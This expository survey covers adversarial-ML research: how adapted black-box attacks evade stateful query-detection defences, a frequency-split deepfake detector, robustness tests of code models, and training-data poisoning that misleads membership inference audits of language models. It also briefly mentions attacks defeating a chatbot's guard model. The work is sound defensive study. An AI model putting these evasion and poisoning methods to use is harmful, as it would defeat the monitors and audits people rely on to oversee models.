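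Chen and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker can avoid making suspicious queries by building the adversarial example on a different model and sending only the finished picture. They also noted that an attacker who would accept any mistake could just send ordinary photographs, since the classifier got 8% of them wrong.

Closing accounts also does little to stop attackers if they can easily open new ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with earlier queries from all users and rejects any that match. It rounds an image's pixel values, computes hashes of many overlapping stretches of pixels and keeps a small set as a fingerprint. Two nearly identical images share most of their hashes. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and no attack succeeded, even when the attacker continued after being detected.

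### What a rejection gives away

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, found a weakness in this design. Hooda was one of the study's three joint first authors. Their main point is that a rejection shows the attacker that a query was too close to an earlier one, while an answer shows that it was far enough away. The attacker can therefore learn roughly how far apart queries must be, then run an ordinary attack with that spacing and replace any query that the service still rejects. This works even if the attacker doesn't know which defence the service uses.

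The researchers adapted six existing attacks in this way and allowed each up to 100,000 queries per example. Three of the defences they tested reject queries: Blacklight, PIHA (which also compares image hashes) and IIoT-SDA (which protects a malware detector for industrial devices). The image tests used CIFAR-10, the larger photographs of ImageNet, and CelebaHQ, a set of celebrity faces.

| Defence | Data | Best unmodified attack | Weakest adapted attack | Best adapted attack |
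|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81% | 99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| Blacklight | CelebaHQ | 0% | 73% | 100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 29% | 67% | 99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 28% | 46% | 100% |
| PIHA | CelebaHQ | 39% | 70% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malicious software | 91% | 30% | 100% |

Blacklight's results are the most striking because it had stopped every unmodified attack. Some adapted attacks still failed often, but an attacker can use whichever works best. IIoT-SDA was already weak, since one unmodified attack beat it 91% of the time.

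The fourth defence was the original system from Chen and colleagues. Newer attacks beat it without adaptation because they need so few queries that an attacker can just switch accounts. Two of these attacks needed only two or three accounts on average, but their task was easier because any wrong label counted as a success. Attacks that had to produce a chosen label, as in the 2019 tests, needed 18 to 21 accounts.

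Getting past the Blacklight defense was also cheap. On CIFAR-10, one attack needed about 900 queries against an undefended model and 1,540 against one protected by Blacklight. The extra queries would cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest extra cost the researchers estimated was about $18.

They also looked for simple fixes. Making Blacklight's matching more sensitive raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together left attack success rates between 63% and 95%. Google restricted its fine-tuning service to limit what attackers could learn, but limiting that information is harder here because the attacker can see each rejection. The service could return random labels instead of rejections, but an attacker might detect them from the pattern of answers, and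 a random label might be the mistake the attacker wanted.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns images. In a small test on film reviews, Blacklight cut the success rate of a word-swapping attack from 100% to 0%, but an adapted version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time. The adapted attack changed a fifth of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

### The price of false alarms

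A defender could catch widely spaced attack queries by flagging any query even slightly similar to an earlier one, but would then reject many honest customers' queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) works out how this trade-off limits detection.

They began with a simplified model in which an image is a list of $d$ numbers. The defence rounds each number to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the rounded list matches an earlier one. The attacker makes a new query by adding random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each number. If the defence wrongly flags a share $\alpha^{fp}$ of ordinary queries, the share of attack queries it detects, $\alpha^{det}$, satisfies

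$$\alpha^{det} \le 1 - \left(2 - 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)\right)^{d}\left(1 - \alpha^{fp}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Take an image of a single number and a false-alarm rate of 1%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the defence can detect at most 69% of attack queries. If the attacker doubles the noise to $\beta = 1$, the limit falls to 39%. Accepting ten times as many false alarms raises these limits only to 71% and 44%, so in this example the attacker gains much more from spacing queries out than the defender gains from tolerating false alarms.

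For longer lists, the formula sets a higher limit on detection than it needs to. It counts a query as escaping only if the noise changes every rounded number, although changing one is enough to break the match. With two numbers, $\beta = 0.5$ and a 1% false alarm rate, the formula gives a limit of 90%, but counting every escape lowers it to 47%. Neither figure describes a real system, because defences such as Blacklight also flag partial matches.

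Hooda and colleagues proved a more general version and checked the pattern on Blacklight and PIHA, using up to a million images to measure false alarms. Detecting more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and wider spacing made the trade-off worse. But wider spacing also makes the attacker's estimate of the best direction less accurate. The theory doesn't settle whether attacks can still succeed with less accurate estimates, but experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that against these defences they usually can.

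Later researchers have kept working on the idea. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) accepts that adaptive attackers can exploit comparisons of individual queries, and proposes analysing the whole query history. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that similarity checks may flag harmless sequences, such as stills from a security camera. The simplified model leaves out customers who submit such sequences, because it assumes that ordinary images are well spread out.

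### Splitting an image among several detectors

In *D4*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) tried to make a deepfake detector harder to fool. Deepfakes here are pictures that an image generator made from scratch. An attacker who can query such a detector may find a faint change to a fake that makes the detector accept it as real.

Detectors used together tend to learn the same weak clues, so one alteration can fool them all. D4 gives each detector different information. It describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine grain, and divides these frequencies among four models with no overlap. The frequencies can be split this way because generators leave traces across the whole range. A simple detector performed well with about 6% of the frequencies, chosen at random, but did much worse with a similar share of the pixels.

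The attacker must now fool several models at once, and a change to one model's frequencies does nothing to the others. The researchers expressed this as the number $k$ of independent directions in which an alteration can succeed. If the system calls an image fake whenever any of its $n$ models does, and the models are about equally sensitive, then

$$k \approx \frac{\epsilon^2 \lVert g \rVert^2}{n\gamma^2}$$

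Here $\epsilon$ is the largest alteration allowed, $g$ is one model's gradient and $\gamma$ is how far its loss must rise before it makes a mistake. Using four models leaves an attacker a quarter as many directions as one of them would alone, but that one model uses only a quarter of the frequencies. The formula therefore doesn't show that D4 is better than a single detector that uses all of them, and that claim depends on the experiments.

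The researchers ran six black-box attacks on fake pictures of bedrooms, with up to 50,000 queries per picture. The most successful attack fooled D4 28% of the time, and it fooled a single detector with the same kind of training and access to every frequency 93% of the time. Against each of three earlier combined detectors, at least one attack succeeded at least 97% of the time. However, splitting the frequencies lowered average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, from 98% to 93% on unaltered pictures.

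D4 did less well on unfamiliar images. Its average precision fell to 78% on images with added random noise, and to between 59% and 67% on images from GANs, an older family of generators it had not trained on. It may also fail on future generators that leave no traces in an image's frequencies. The researchers did not test white-box attackers.

The researchers tested one attack that removes frequency traces, and it hardly affected D4. They ran the six black-box attacks with default settings, and none of the six was designed around the way D4 divides an image. Blacklight also looked strong until attackers adapted to it, so the 28% measures how well existing attacks work, not the best an attacker could do.

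*PRP* (2024), of which Hooda was joint first author, reported that attackers could also defeat a second model that checks a chatbot's answers.

### Whether code models understand programs

At Google, Hooda applied a similar kind of test to models that write code. Small changes that shouldn't matter can reveal whether a model relies on a program's logic or on its appearance. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) took correct solutions to programming problems and rewrote them without changing what they did. They cut off the original and rewritten programs at the same place, asked a model to finish both, and ran the completed programs against the problem's tests.

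Let $A$ be 1 if a completed program passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any. For an original fragment $x$ and its rewritten version $x'$, the effect of the change is $|A(x') - A(x)|$, averaged over many problems. A model unaffected by irrelevant changes would score zero. The measure also counts failures that turn into successes, so it measures how sensitive a model is to the change, not exactly how much accuracy it loses.

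The researchers tested ten models: StarCoder, three sizes each of Llama 2 and Code Llama, and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. The changes covered four concepts.

| Concept | Change to the program | Average effect across models |
|---|---|---|
| Names don't affect what a program does | Give variables random names, or shuffle their names | 12–29% |
| Reversing a condition swaps its two branches | Reverse an if-else condition | 16–33% |
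| The order of independent statements doesn't matter | Swap two such statements | 5–13% |
| A name refers to a particular stored value | Rename a variable from its second assignment onwards | 5–34% |

In one example, a program had to add the larger of two numbers to a total. StarCoder completed it correctly when the condition checked whether the first number was larger. When the researchers reversed the condition, StarCoder's code still added the first number, which was now wrong.

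Memorisation may explain some of these errors. In StarCoder's training data, "greater than" appeared 3.8 times as often as its opposite, "less than or equal to". Replacing the more common operator with the less common one changed correctness by 16.9 points, while the reverse replacement changed it by only 1.5. Two other pairs of operators showed the same pattern. The evidence is suggestive but covers only one model and three pairs.

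Larger models were generally less sensitive to the changes. Training on code helped with variable names, but didn't reliably help with conditions or stored values. The lowest figures in the last row come from a set of only 22 programs. On a larger set of harder problems, the effect ranged from 18% to 34%.

These results may not all measure understanding. Good variable names help a reader see what a program is for, and shuffled names are misleading, so a human programmer would probably make more mistakes too. The reversed conditions are better evidence, because the model has all the information it needs to choose the right branch.

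Newer models are much better at code, but some still do worse when the same program is written differently. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on predicting what short programs do. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 99.2% on the original programs and about 76.4% after the researchers renamed variables or rewrote the code without changing its meaning. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on the originals and lost less accuracy on the altered versions. Predicting what a program does is a different task from completing one, so these scores don't measure how much models have improved on the 2024 test.

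Longer programs are also difficult for models. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026), which used 480 problems from whole Python projects, found that leading models often infer what code is meant to do but struggle to work out what happens when it runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) found similar gaps across 400 cases, but cautions that they don't prove any particular fault inside the models.

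*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that a model's robustness ranking against other models can change when it runs inside a different coding agent.

### Whether a text was in the training data

A membership inference test is meant to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Authors might use one in a copyright dispute, and auditors might use one to check a company's account of its training data. Most of these tests rely on the model's loss, which is usually lower for text it was trained on because the model assigns that text a higher probability. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can plant text in the training data can make these tests give the wrong answer.

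Earlier researchers had found the tests unreliable, partly because it was unclear what should count as a match. For example, it was unclear whether a model trained on a paraphrase of a sentence should count as having trained on the sentence itself. Some proposed counting closely related texts as well as exact copies. Mangaokar and colleagues showed that this doesn't solve the problem, because what the tests respond to differs from what any such definition counts as related.

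An attacker can exploit the difference to make the test wrong in either direction. Suppose a company has excluded a novel from its training data, along with everything the parties agree is related to it. A disgruntled author could publish text that falls just outside the agreed definition but affects the model much as the novel would, so the test would wrongly indicate that the company had used the book. An attacker could also replace a related text with one that still counts as related but leaves little trace in the model, so that the test misses it.

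The researchers proved that a test's accuracy makes it more vulnerable. Let $S$ be the average score a test gives a text when the training data contains something related to it, minus the average when it doesn't. For an attacker able to replace all the related texts,

$$S_{\text{clean}} + S_{\text{poisoned}} \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the ones they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, $\delta$ is zero. A test that scores members 0.2 higher on clean data must then score them at least 0.2 lower on poisoned data.

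They tested this by fine-tuning Pythia, a family of open models, on about 100,000 texts. They measured the chance that a test would score a random member of the training data above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The five tests were weak even on clean data, scoring between 0.51 and 0.65. After poisoning, 39 of 40 results fell below 0.5. With a shared run of seven tokens counted as a match, poisoning lowered the score of the most accurate test on one dataset from 0.647 to 0.089.

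Hiding a member took one replaced text, but making a non-member look like a member took ten. Disguising up to 500 non-members could therefore take as many as 5,000 planted texts, or about 5% of the training data. A real attacker would probably care about only a few texts and need to plant far fewer. The researchers didn't test the attack on pre-training because of the cost. Models learn from vastly more text at that stage, so it is unclear whether ten planted texts would be enough.
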